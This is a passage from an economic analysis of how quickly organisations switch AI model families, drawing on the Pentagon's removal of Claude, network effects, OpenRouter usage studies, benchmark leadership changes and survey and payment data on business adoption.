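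The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under another law, and a separate appeals court in Washington was hearing that case. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the designation by two votes to one (Reuters in Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In November Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

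The Pentagon finished removing Claude before the dispute was settled. Even if Anthropic eventually wins, the military will already have other models in place, and the switching costs that once helped keep it on Claude will discourage it from going back.

### Security approval and engineering

Early estimates of how long the Pentagon would need to switch models ranged from minutes to a year and a half, largely because people were estimating different tasks.

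The model itself was the quickest part to replace. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models" (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Rebuilding the software around it would take longer. Palantir had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows, and would have to rebuild parts of the system, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026). Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon expected to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data.

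Accreditation, the security approval software needs to run on a classified network, was a separate obstacle. Joe Saunders, head of the security company RunSafe, told Reuters it could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". BTW Media warns against treating Saunders's estimate as a forecast for ordinary companies, most of which need no such approval.

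In *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools*, people familiar with the dispute expected the military to wait at least three months for an equally powerful tool on its classified networks. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that just starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

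The Pentagon finished well before Saunders's 12 months. One likely reason is that the military runs its own accreditation, so its leaders could have the replacements reviewed first, which a bank that needs a regulator's approval could not do. The Pentagon also had some experience with the rivals' models, which were already running on unclassified systems.

Signing contracts took little time by comparison. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that seven companies had signed by 1 May. If the Maven work did move "months" before September, much of the engineering and approval for the military's best-known AI system took place between March and early summer.

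Removing a model is also easier than replacing it. In March an official told Reuters that some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel. This work would count as moved off Claude even though the staff had lost a useful tool. The end of use in October is therefore firm evidence of how quickly the Pentagon could leave, but weaker evidence of how quickly it could do so without its work getting worse.

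### Staff who hoped to keep Claude

Many people who had to carry out the order disagreed with it. Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters in March that they considered Claude better than the alternatives. One contractor complained that Grok, xAI's model, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, expecting the government and Anthropic to reach an agreement before the deadline.

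Contractors also had to decide whether to commit fully to a new supplier or leave in a way that would let them return quickly. Doing as little as possible could make sense while the court cases might still reverse the order, so contractors probably spent some of the seven months waiting rather than switching.

By September, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He was not a neutral judge, and he may have been comparing new ChatGPT models with an older Claude. Still, the rivals had released better models since March, and people often come to like a tool once they have learned it. The complaints of the first few weeks may therefore be a poor guide to how users felt six months later.

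Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official was mainly complaining that the military's unclassified AI service, GenAI.mil, did not let users build agents or connect the models to their email, so the comparison is limited evidence that Claude is the better model. A company that changes models can also find its work slower if the new one comes with fewer functions, even when the model itself is as good.

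Michael said the Pentagon's mistake had been to depend on a single model, whichever company made it, because the lead could change every month. The Pentagon now uses several suppliers instead of replacing Claude with just one, which should make it easier to leave any one of them.

### Contractors and other customers

Some smaller organisations reacted much faster than the Pentagon. Within days, ten defence start-ups backed away from using Claude for defence work and began looking for replacements, according to CNBC reporting that McNamee cites. They had fewer systems to change and more to lose by appearing slow, because a start-up may depend on one military customer. Finishing the replacement may have taken them longer than those few days.

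Hegseth had claimed that military contractors could do no business at all with Anthropic, but the March memo covered only their work on Pentagon contracts. A contractor might therefore have to remove Claude from a missile project while its accountants went on using it. For such a company, the order led to multihoming rather than a complete departure.

Most companies did not have to leave. Microsoft, Google and Amazon continued to offer Claude to customers for work unrelated to defence, according to BTW Media. Anthropic says the designation has still cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though it made that claim while suing the government and so had an interest in a high figure. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, so if the claim is even roughly right, most of the loss came from other customers. Some of them may have left voluntarily because they feared the government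 would extend the ban, or because they wanted to sell to the military later.

Governments can thus make customers leave a model for reasons that have little to do with which model is best, much as Britain's controls kept countries in the sterling area. Someone who saw only the market shares might take these departures as a sign that a rival had become better.

### Nineteen days without two Claude models

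On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Two days after the withdrawal, RT en Español's *Pentágono defiende la expulsión de Anthropic tras el pulso del Gobierno* (2026) reported that Anthropic had called the restrictions a "misunderstanding".

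Unlike the Pentagon, these customers had lost only particular models and could replace them without leaving the family. An older Claude model would usually have been the easiest substitute, because a company could keep its contract, its security approval and most of its interface code. A company that had chosen Claude for tasks only the best models could do had a stronger reason to try GPT or Gemini.

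The expected length of the interruption also mattered. In the invented example used earlier for migration costs, moving to a rival cost $40,000 more than staying in the family and gained the company $15,000 a month. Over 19 days the gain would be about $9,500, less than a quarter of the extra cost. A company expecting a six-month interruption would have counted on gaining $90,000, and the move would have looked worthwhile. On 12 June nobody could be sure how long the interruption would last.

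A company that already used two model families could avoid most of this problem by sending its harder tasks to the other supplier until July. Monthly token counts for each model would show whether a company had moved work temporarily, moved it permanently, or switched to an older Claude model.

Government restrictions can also affect the rivals that customers might switch to. Lawfare also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If a government restricts the newest models of several American developers at once, customers may have to use older models whichever family they choose.

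### How far these cases apply to ordinary companies

For a company that leaves voluntarily, the lag has two parts:

lag = time before the company decides to move + time needed to move

The Pentagon's staff could delay, but the order gave the department itself almost no choice. The department's seven months are evidence of how long a move takes, but they don't show how long a company would wait before leaving for a model that was, say, 5% better, or whether it would leave at all.

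Seven months was enough for one very large organisation to leave, but it may not be the shortest time the work could take. The Pentagon had 214 days and took about 220, and organisations often use all the time they have. With a three-month deadline, it might have finished sooner, but with more tasks done by hand.

The Pentagon was slower in some respects than most companies would be, because it needed approval for classified networks, it was fighting a war, and its staff had to give up a tool that many of them preferred. A company that moves to a better model should meet less resistance. But the Pentagon could order people to comply and could speed up its own approvals, and several suppliers were eager to take Anthropic's place. Most customers have less influence over their suppliers.

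Its use of Claude may also have been easier to replace than a modern company's. Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than to an agent acting on its own, though Reuters found that some developers had built agents. A company whose agents have run its accounts or customer service for a year could have much more to rebuild.

Still, if an organisation as large and heavily regulated as the Pentagon can leave a model family in seven months, the work of switching is unlikely to keep most companies on a worse one for several years. A delay that long would need another explanation, such as the gain from switching being too small to justify the effort, or the incumbent soon catching up.

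## Does a model family become more useful because other companies use it?

A merchant who wanted to pay in dollars in 1920 needed a supplier willing to accept them. A company can draft its contracts with Claude without the other side's consent, because the other side receives an ordinary document that it can read with GPT or without any AI. It may never learn which model wrote the document.

AI models therefore have almost none of the direct network effect that economists usually credit with protecting sterling. For AI models, the direct part of b in the earlier tipping example, the gain from matching other users, is close to zero. But a popular family could still help its customers indirectly.

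| What grows with the number of customers | How each customer might benefit | Type of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tools and connectors | The model can do more jobs | Indirect network effect |
| Trained staff and public know-how | Hiring and solving problems get cheaper | Indirect network effect |
| Usage data | The developer can improve the model | Indirect network effect, through quality |
| Revenue | The developer can afford a better next model | Economy of scale |

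A supplier has economies of scale when its cost per unit falls as it sells more. If two developers each spend $500 million on a model, the one with a million customers has spent $500 per customer and the one with 250,000 has spent $2,000.

Usage data and revenue help the incumbent build a better model. If a rival's model is better anyway, the data and revenue give customers little reason to stay, except the hope that the incumbent will catch up. Tools built for the incumbent's model and staff trained to use it are a stronger reason to stay, because they could make that model more useful to customers even though it is worse.

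### Tools and shared standards

A model can do more for a company if it can reach the company's calendar, sales records and code, but someone has to write software connecting it to each one. If every model family needed its own connectors, software makers would write them for the most popular family first, as they do for popular computers in Klemperer's example.

But AI developers now share a standard for these connections, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created. Connecting 200 tools to three model families separately would take 600 pieces of software. With a common protocol, it would take 203, one for each tool and one for each family. A tool built for Claude's users then also works with ChatGPT.

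By December 2025, 10,000 servers were using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and developers were downloading its software kits 97 million times a month, according to the project's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). Download counts are a poor measure of users, since programs often download the same kit repeatedly. It matters more that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all supported the protocol. That month Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is under the Linux Foundation, and OpenAI also contributed a project (Linux Foundation, 2025). In January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic launched a jointly developed extension that lets tools show interactive screens inside an AI application, the Agentic AI Foundation reported.

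The network effect belongs mainly to the protocol, MCP, rather than to any one model family. Each new tool makes MCP more useful, and a company keeps that benefit when it switches model families.

Copied interface formats have a similar effect. Google, DeepSeek and others accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a program written for GPT often needs only small changes to use their models. Routing services make switching even easier. OpenRouter, the largest, sells access to hundreds of models through one account and API, and customers can switch models by editing one piece of text. It charges a modest 5.5% fee when customers buy credits.

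Even with shared formats, a new model may use a tool less well than the old one did, as the earlier tests of agent software showed.

### Trained staff and shared know-how

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theoretical model of what a company learns from using one AI model family. In the first period, the company adapts the incumbent's model for its own users, which lowers its cost of adapting that family again. In the second period, a rival offers another model. If the learning is strong enough, the incumbent charges a low fee at first so that the company will build up experience and stay.

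The theory includes only one company that adapts models, so only the company's own past experience ties it to the incumbent. That tie is a switching cost. The incumbent finds it harder to keep the company if some of that experience is useful with the rival's model.

Individual users describe something similar. One person interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) kept using Gemini for questions about hobbies because it already had information about their interest in birds, and giving another model the same information would have taken too much effort. This reason for staying with Gemini doesn't depend on whether anyone else uses it.

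A network effect would arise if a company could benefit from experience gained elsewhere, for instance by hiring people who already knew Claude or copying published solutions. This probably happens to some extent. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* counts more than 1.1 million public projects that use a software kit for language models, so there is a lot of public code to learn from. But that total covers all model families, and many people learn more than one. In a survey of 237 users of AI assistants, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 82% had used at least two models in the past six months and 53% at least three. The respondents were unusually interested in technology, but so are many of the people companies hire to work with AI. A company that switches to another family may therefore find that much of its staff already knows it.

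### Usage data

A developer with more users can learn more about where its model fails. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a loop in which users generate data, the data improve the AI, and the better AI attracts more users, until a few firms have most of the market. Ciuriak (2026) also expects "winner takes most" markets, partly because of steep economies of scale in data. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) shows mathematically that if the effect of data is strong enough, a small early lead can grow until one firm dominates. This result doesn't establish whether the effect is that strong in practice.

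OpenAI's lead over its rivals shrank even though ChatGPT had far more users than any of them in 2023. If a model family became more useful because other companies used it, that lead should have grown. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracks the highest-scoring model on a combined index of public tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 each led for about a year. From around April 2024 other developers began to take the lead, and by 2025 it was changing hands more often and by smaller margins.

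Several things may weaken the loop. Contracts can forbid a developer from training on a business customer's data. Some of the most useful records, such as which lines of suggested code a programmer accepts, may go to the company that runs the coding application rather than to the model's developer. Rivals can also train their models to imitate a leading model's answers, and so gain part of what the leader has learned.

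### Revenue that pays for the next model

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, however many customers it ends up with. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that to repay its development cost at a profit margin of 60%, a model needs sales four weeks after launch to run at an annual rate of 2.6 to 3.1 times that cost. Sales have to be this high early on because newer models will soon take most of the market. A model that cost $500 million would need sales of roughly $1.3 to $1.6 billion a year at that point.

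Few developers can reach such figures, so economies of scale probably limit how many rivals a leader has. They protect it less from the rivals that remain, because Google can fund its models from its other businesses and younger companies can use investors' money. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a release puts one leading developer ahead of the others, its lead in measured capability shrinks at a rate that would halve it in about 12 to 17 months. The extra revenue seems to last longer, since they found no measurable decline in it within a year.

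### Bundling with office software and cloud contracts

Microsoft and Google can keep AI customers for reasons that have little to do with their models. Google includes Gemini in Workspace, its email and office software, and Microsoft builds Copilot into its business products. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) calls this indirect lock-in. Ramp, which handles other companies' spending, thinks its data undercount Google's customers because many never pay for Gemini separately.

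Suppose a company with 100 employees already has Gemini in its office package. Adding Claude at $20 per employee per month would cost another $24,000 a year, so Claude's advantage over Gemini would have to be worth at least that much. To stop paying for Gemini, the company might have to replace the whole package and move its email and every shared document. Office software also has network effects of its own, since colleagues and clients exchange files and edit them together. The company may therefore keep paying for Gemini because of the office package, even though the model itself is easy to replace.

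The bundle protects whoever sells it, which may not be the model's developer. Demirer and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure cloud offered OpenAI's closed models for years and later added Anthropic's, so Microsoft can keep a customer that leaves GPT for Claude. Google owns both the bundle and the model, so bundling protects Gemini more directly. Bundling doesn't guarantee that employees will use Gemini, though, and those with free access to it may still do their most demanding work in Claude.

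### What happens when a better model appears

If customers gained a lot from using the same model family as everyone else, they would be slow to switch to a better model even where switching was easy. OpenRouter is a good place to test this because it removes much of the technical work of switching but leaves any network effects in place.

Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) tracked the daily use of 249 models there between January and April 2025. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell sharply, while use of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained users within weeks, without a clear loss for any rival. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop where Fradkin presented this research, concludes that a new model rarely draws its demand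 from other developers' customers.

A longer record gives a very different result from this apparent loyalty to a family. Zhang and colleagues followed 358 model versions from 41 developers on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. The typical leading version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. Over the first year, newer models from rivals took about four fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on the method.

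The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Fradkin looked for a fall in the number of tokens a model processed, while Zhang and colleagues measured its share of a market that was growing very fast. OpenRouter's revenue rose about twelvefold during a typical leading version's first year. Among the versions still on sale after that year, the median had lost more than 90% of its share but only 8% of its revenue. Rivals could therefore gain a great deal without taking the older model's existing work. Fradkin also compared the weeks before and after a single release, and competing models arrived so often that no one release would account for much of the decline.

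New customers were only part of the reason, because existing customers also gave newer models a growing share of their work. Zhang and colleagues examined 277 applications that bought models through OpenRouter. Within these applications, a leading version's share of the work fell at a rate that would halve it in about 12 weeks.

The same study tests whether buyers prefer to stay with one developer. On its scale, 0 means that buyers see a newer model from the same developer as no closer a substitute than a rival's, and values near 1 mean that they hardly look outside the family. The estimate is 0.21, with a likely range of 0.03 to 0.39, so buyers show some loyalty, but not much. This loyalty may come from familiar interfaces or contract terms as well as network effects.

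Zhang and colleagues also estimate how fast buyers adjust, using an equation like the one economists fitted to currency reserves. They find a half-life of about five and a half weeks, compared with about nine years for reserves.

The difference is so large partly because OpenRouter attracts customers who want to switch. Large companies with negotiated contracts mostly don't use it, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to move more slowly. If contracts and testing are what slow those companies down, OpenRouter's figures would still be useful evidence that network effects are weak. The figures would be less useful if large companies were also more influenced by what others use than OpenRouter's customers are.

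Some users stay with a model for months. *State of AI* (2026), an industry study of 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, found that about 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still active five months later. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a similar share of those who started in June. Most other groups left much faster. The study suggests that the users who stayed had a problem no earlier model could solve, and built their systems around the first one that could. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports much lower retention, with only 4% to 7% of accounts that tried a model still active on it in the twelfth week. It covers many more models, including ones that people tried once and dropped, and it counts activity in a week rather than a month.

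Retention does not depend on other customers in either study. A company whose problem only Claude could solve would have kept it even if nobody else had bought it. MIT FutureTech gives similar explanations for why older models keep users on OpenRouter: testing a new model may be expensive, a company may have built its application around the old one, or the old one may suit it better.

### How many companies use more than one model?

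A company that already uses two families can move work between them without waiting for anyone else. Fradkin found that four popular applications, two for programming and two for chat, each used a mix of models. But users of a coding application such as Cline can choose their own model, so the mix may reflect many users' choices rather than one company with several suppliers.

Demirer and colleagues examined individual firms' records from Microsoft's Azure. The share of firms that used only one model in a given month fell from more than 75% in mid-2023 to slightly over 50% in mid-2025. Most of the others still relied on a single model for more than 90% of their use, a pattern they interpret as experimentation.

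These figures count models rather than families. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's, so a firm that tried two versions of GPT counted as using several models. A firm that used GPT on Azure and bought Claude elsewhere might appear to use only one model. In Ramp's payment data, about half of the businesses that pay Anthropic or OpenAI pay both, which suggests more overlap between suppliers.

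A company that uses a second model for only 5% of its work could still find it much easier to leave the first, because it has already signed a contract for the second model, completed a security review and learned something about how the model behaves.

### The best case for strong network effects

The most persuasive evidence that a popular model can keep customers after a rival improves comes from programming. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens read and scored 60% on a coding test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73%. Programmers on OpenRouter still used Claude more. According to *State of AI*, Claude received over 60% of spending on programming for most of the period studied.

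A network effect could explain this. If most programmers use Claude, the makers of coding tools will adapt their products to it first. The tools then work best with Claude, which attracts more programmers and gives Anthropic more data and revenue. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* includes a broader version of the argument, in which scale and network effects together lock in people who believe they could easily leave. It adds that companies using large models through APIs complain of high switching costs. The lasting revenue that Zhang and colleagues found after a developer's successful release would also be consistent with a network effect.

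Fradkin suggests integration with coding tools as a possible explanation, but also brand loyalty or qualities that tests don't measure. If Claude was better at everyday programming than its score implied, its customers weren't staying with something worse.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a leading model loses its share faster in programming than in other uses. This suggests that specialised outside tools don't keep customers in place, since programming probably has more of them than any other use of language models.

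| Use on OpenRouter | Share of classified tokens | Time for a leading version to lose half its share of that use |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks |
| Legal | 1% | 22 weeks |
| Health | 1% | 38 weeks |

Measured capability also mattered most in programming, where an advantage of one standard deviation multiplied a model's share by about 20, compared with roughly 5 to 10 in most other uses. These estimates track model versions rather than families, so some of the share that an old Claude model lost in programming went to a newer Claude model.

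Later events also suggest that Claude's hold on programmers was limited. In August 2025 xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap coding model, and it soon replaced Claude as the most used model for programming on OpenRouter. xAI offered it free for part of that time, so its popularity doesn't show that programmers thought it was better, only that a low enough price could outweigh whatever they gained from using the same model as other programmers.

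The change since then has been larger. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study in which closed models, which only their developers and selected partners can offer, processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2025. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American developers processed 23%. The two figures cover different groups of developers, and the fall in token share exaggerates the loss of revenue, because open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens in the earlier period and closed ones $1.86. Total use of the four developers' models also kept rising. Still, such a large shift would be hard to explain if most customers gained much from using the same model family as everyone else.

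The evidence is weaker for large companies. They may hire consultants who specialise in one family, or buy industry software that its maker has tested with only one. Other companies' choices could then affect theirs, and records from OpenRouter would show very little of this effect.

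## How fast have companies moved when a rival's models became better?

On some measures, more companies now use Anthropic's Claude than OpenAI's GPT, which had a long head start. The change took roughly one to two years from the release of the Claude model that seems to have started it. But GPT was ahead on general tests for most of that time, so companies weren't simply choosing the model with the highest score.

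### Which developer had the best model

The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into one index of how capable models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. Another 17 models took first place between February 2024 and June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. The table shows the main changes, and its last rows come from Epoch's later reports.

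| Date | First place on the index | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI |
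| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 Pro | Disputed |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Tied |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the top two places | Anthropic and OpenAI |

Developers stayed in the lead longer than individual models did, because they often beat their own leading model with a newer one. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led for a combined 194 days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led for 84 days, which is not much time for a large company to test a new supplier and switch to it.

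The June 2026 entry shows how small some leads are. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, and that this was Anthropic's first lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other Epoch figures put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. Each score's uncertainty range is more than 11 points wide, so the order of the two models means very little.

People who compare models' answers also find the leading models close. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had a rating of 1,503 on a public voting site and OpenAI's had 1,481, according to Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026). Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the Anthropic model about 53% of the time.

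Anthropic gained most of its business customers between September 2024 and June 2026, a period when no Claude model led Epoch's index.

One explanation is that companies cared more about programming than about the average of 50 tests. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Two months later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 11 fields of professional work but called it bad at software engineering. These results are too recent to show that Claude was better at programming in 2025, but they do show that a company can have good reasons to buy the model ranked second overall.

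### Leads that lasted a few weeks

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, publishes a similar index. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 led it with 50 points, one more than Claude Opus 4.5 and two more than Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. By 19 February Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 57 points, four more than the next model, and cost less than half as much to run, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

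The lead changed hands faster in the autumn. Claude Fable 5.1 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index on 1 September with 66 points (24/7 Wall St., *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more*, 2026). Eight days later GPT-6 Astra tied with it at about 40% of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In late October Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index with harder and more private tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58 points to GPT-6 Astra's 57. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then passed Opus 5.5 by a point, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

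A company that always bought from the leader would have moved from Anthropic to Google and back within three weeks. Hardly any company could test a model properly in that time, and switching would have cost more than a company could gain from so short a lead.

It might also have paid more for little benefit. At $26.54 per task, Fable 5.2 was the most expensive of the 73 models whose cost Artificial Analysis calculated. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models offered most of the best combinations of score and cost. In November, a customer who cared about price could reasonably have considered OpenAI ahead, while one who needed the highest score would have chosen Anthropic.

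### Models that customers cannot buy

Companies can switch only to models that are on sale, and by late 2026 developers were holding back some of their strongest models. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the next month, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported the same month that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones.

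The lag doesn't begin when a developer builds a better model but holds it back, just as the dollar's lag in trade credit is best counted from 1914. Holding models back could still affect the lag. It may keep the models on sale closer in quality, which gives customers less reason to switch. But a developer that solved its safety problems first could release a model far ahead of anything its rivals were selling, and the market has not seen a gap like that since GPT-4.

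### Two surveys by investors

In mid-2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical leaders at companies that build AI applications. It asked what share of the AI use in their working software went to each model, and gave larger applications more weight. OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25%, while Anthropic led with 32% and Google had 20%. Menlo's estimates for the end of 2025 put Anthropic at 40%, up from 12% in 2023, and OpenAI at 27%, down from 50%.

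Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), another venture capital firm, has invested in OpenAI, and its survey put OpenAI first. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports the survey, which covered 100 senior executives at large companies, most with revenue above $1 billion. OpenAI received about 56% of these companies' spending on models. 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in production, and 44% used Anthropic's.

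Each result suited the investor that published it, but the samples differ enough to explain much of the gap. Menlo's included start-ups, which tend to spend heavily on programming. The a16z survey left out AI coding start-ups and drew on large companies that had often adopted GPT early. Its sample was not random, and a16z warns that it may include too many advanced users of AI. Wang and colleagues also cite a panel of about 1,000 medium and large companies from the data firm Yipit, in which about 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. This makes OpenAI's lead among bigger companies more believable, although a16z selected the data.

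The executives did not expect OpenAI to lose its lead soon. They thought it would still have 53% of their spending in 2026, with 18% each for Anthropic and Google, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. They also expected their average total spending to rise from $7 million to about $11.6 million. If both forecasts were right, an average company's spending on OpenAI would rise from $3.9 million to $6.1 million even as OpenAI's share fell.

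Large companies were also slower to update. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers in the survey had one of its two newest models in production, but only 46% of OpenAI's customers had GPT-5.2. Many were still using older GPT models because those worked well enough. A rival's higher test score may not matter to these companies, since they haven't adopted the better model their own supplier offers.

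### Ramp's payment data

Ramp processes card payments and bills for more than 85,000 American businesses, and each month it counts how many of them pay each AI developer. Its figures therefore don't depend on what executives remember or hope.

In December 2025, 18 months after the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI reached a record 36.8% of these businesses, while Anthropic had 16.7% (Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*). In March alone, Anthropic rose from 24.4% to 30.6% (Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026)). Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported the crossover in April.

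The May figures were higher for both companies than those first published for April, partly because Ramp had changed its method to capture more of what large customers spend. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* reports that Anthropic rose by 2.5 points in May to 41% and that OpenAI fell by 0.1 points to 39.5%. Ramp did not publish April levels on the new method alongside these figures, but the changes imply 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI.

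| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, old method | 19.5% | 35.9% | −16.4 |
| March, old method | 30.6% | 35.2% | −4.6 |
| April, old method | 34.4% | 32.3% | 2.1 |
| April, new method | 38.5% | 39.6% | −1.1 |
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% | 1.5 |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | 2.9 |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | 4.0 |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | 3.2 |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | 4.2 |

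The revision moves the crossover from April to May, although Ramp described Anthropic in May as "remaining the leader". The one-month change barely affects the lag, but the revision casts some doubt on how many customers OpenAI lost. Under the old method, OpenAI lost 2.9 points in April, or about 8% of its customers. Part of that loss may have been large customers whose payments Ramp had missed, because the revised figures add about 7 points to OpenAI's April level and only 4 to Anthropic's. Joining the old and new series without accounting for the revision would also make it look as if OpenAI had won back 7 points in May.

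Ramp's data are also better evidence about smaller and more technical American businesses than about multinational banks, because large corporations often manage their spending through companies other than Ramp, and many of Ramp's customers are technology firms. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's objection that the company's large business deals "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card". This is only partly fair, since Ramp also counts invoices and bank transfers.

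### The lag depends on what counts as better

Menlo dates the start of Anthropic's rise to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Anthropic took the lead within about a year of that release in Menlo's survey, and after about 22 months in Ramp's first published figures. In the a16z survey, OpenAI was still far ahead at the end of 2025, so the lag among large companies had already lasted more than 18 months.

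The table compares this starting point with other possible ones. Menlo's survey shows only that Anthropic was ahead by early July 2025, so its figures are upper limits.

| Starting date | Menlo, use by builders | Ramp, first published | Ramp, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 16 months | 26 months | 27 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 12 months | 22 months | 23 months |
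| Claude 4 and Claude Code (May 2025) | Under 2 months | 11 months | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Already ahead | 5 months | 6 months |

The choice of June 2024 relies on hindsight, since it is easier to pick out the release that began Anthropic's rise once we know that Anthropic overtook OpenAI. Google's Gemini also took first place on public tests several times, but Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* puts it at only 4.5% of businesses in January 2026. Even if Ramp undercounts Gemini, a list of lags that includes only the successful challenger will make companies look quicker to adopt a better model than they are.

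The movement over those 22 months also wasn't steady. Anthropic had about 4% of Ramp's businesses in January 2025, and its share was still less than half of OpenAI's that December. It then doubled in four months. Although this looks a little like tipping, a simpler explanation is that Claude's newer models and its programming agent, Claude Code, became useful enough to pay for. Most of the new customers added Claude without giving up GPT, and they did not need to wait for anyone else. If so, the later starting dates are more informative, and companies moved within a year.

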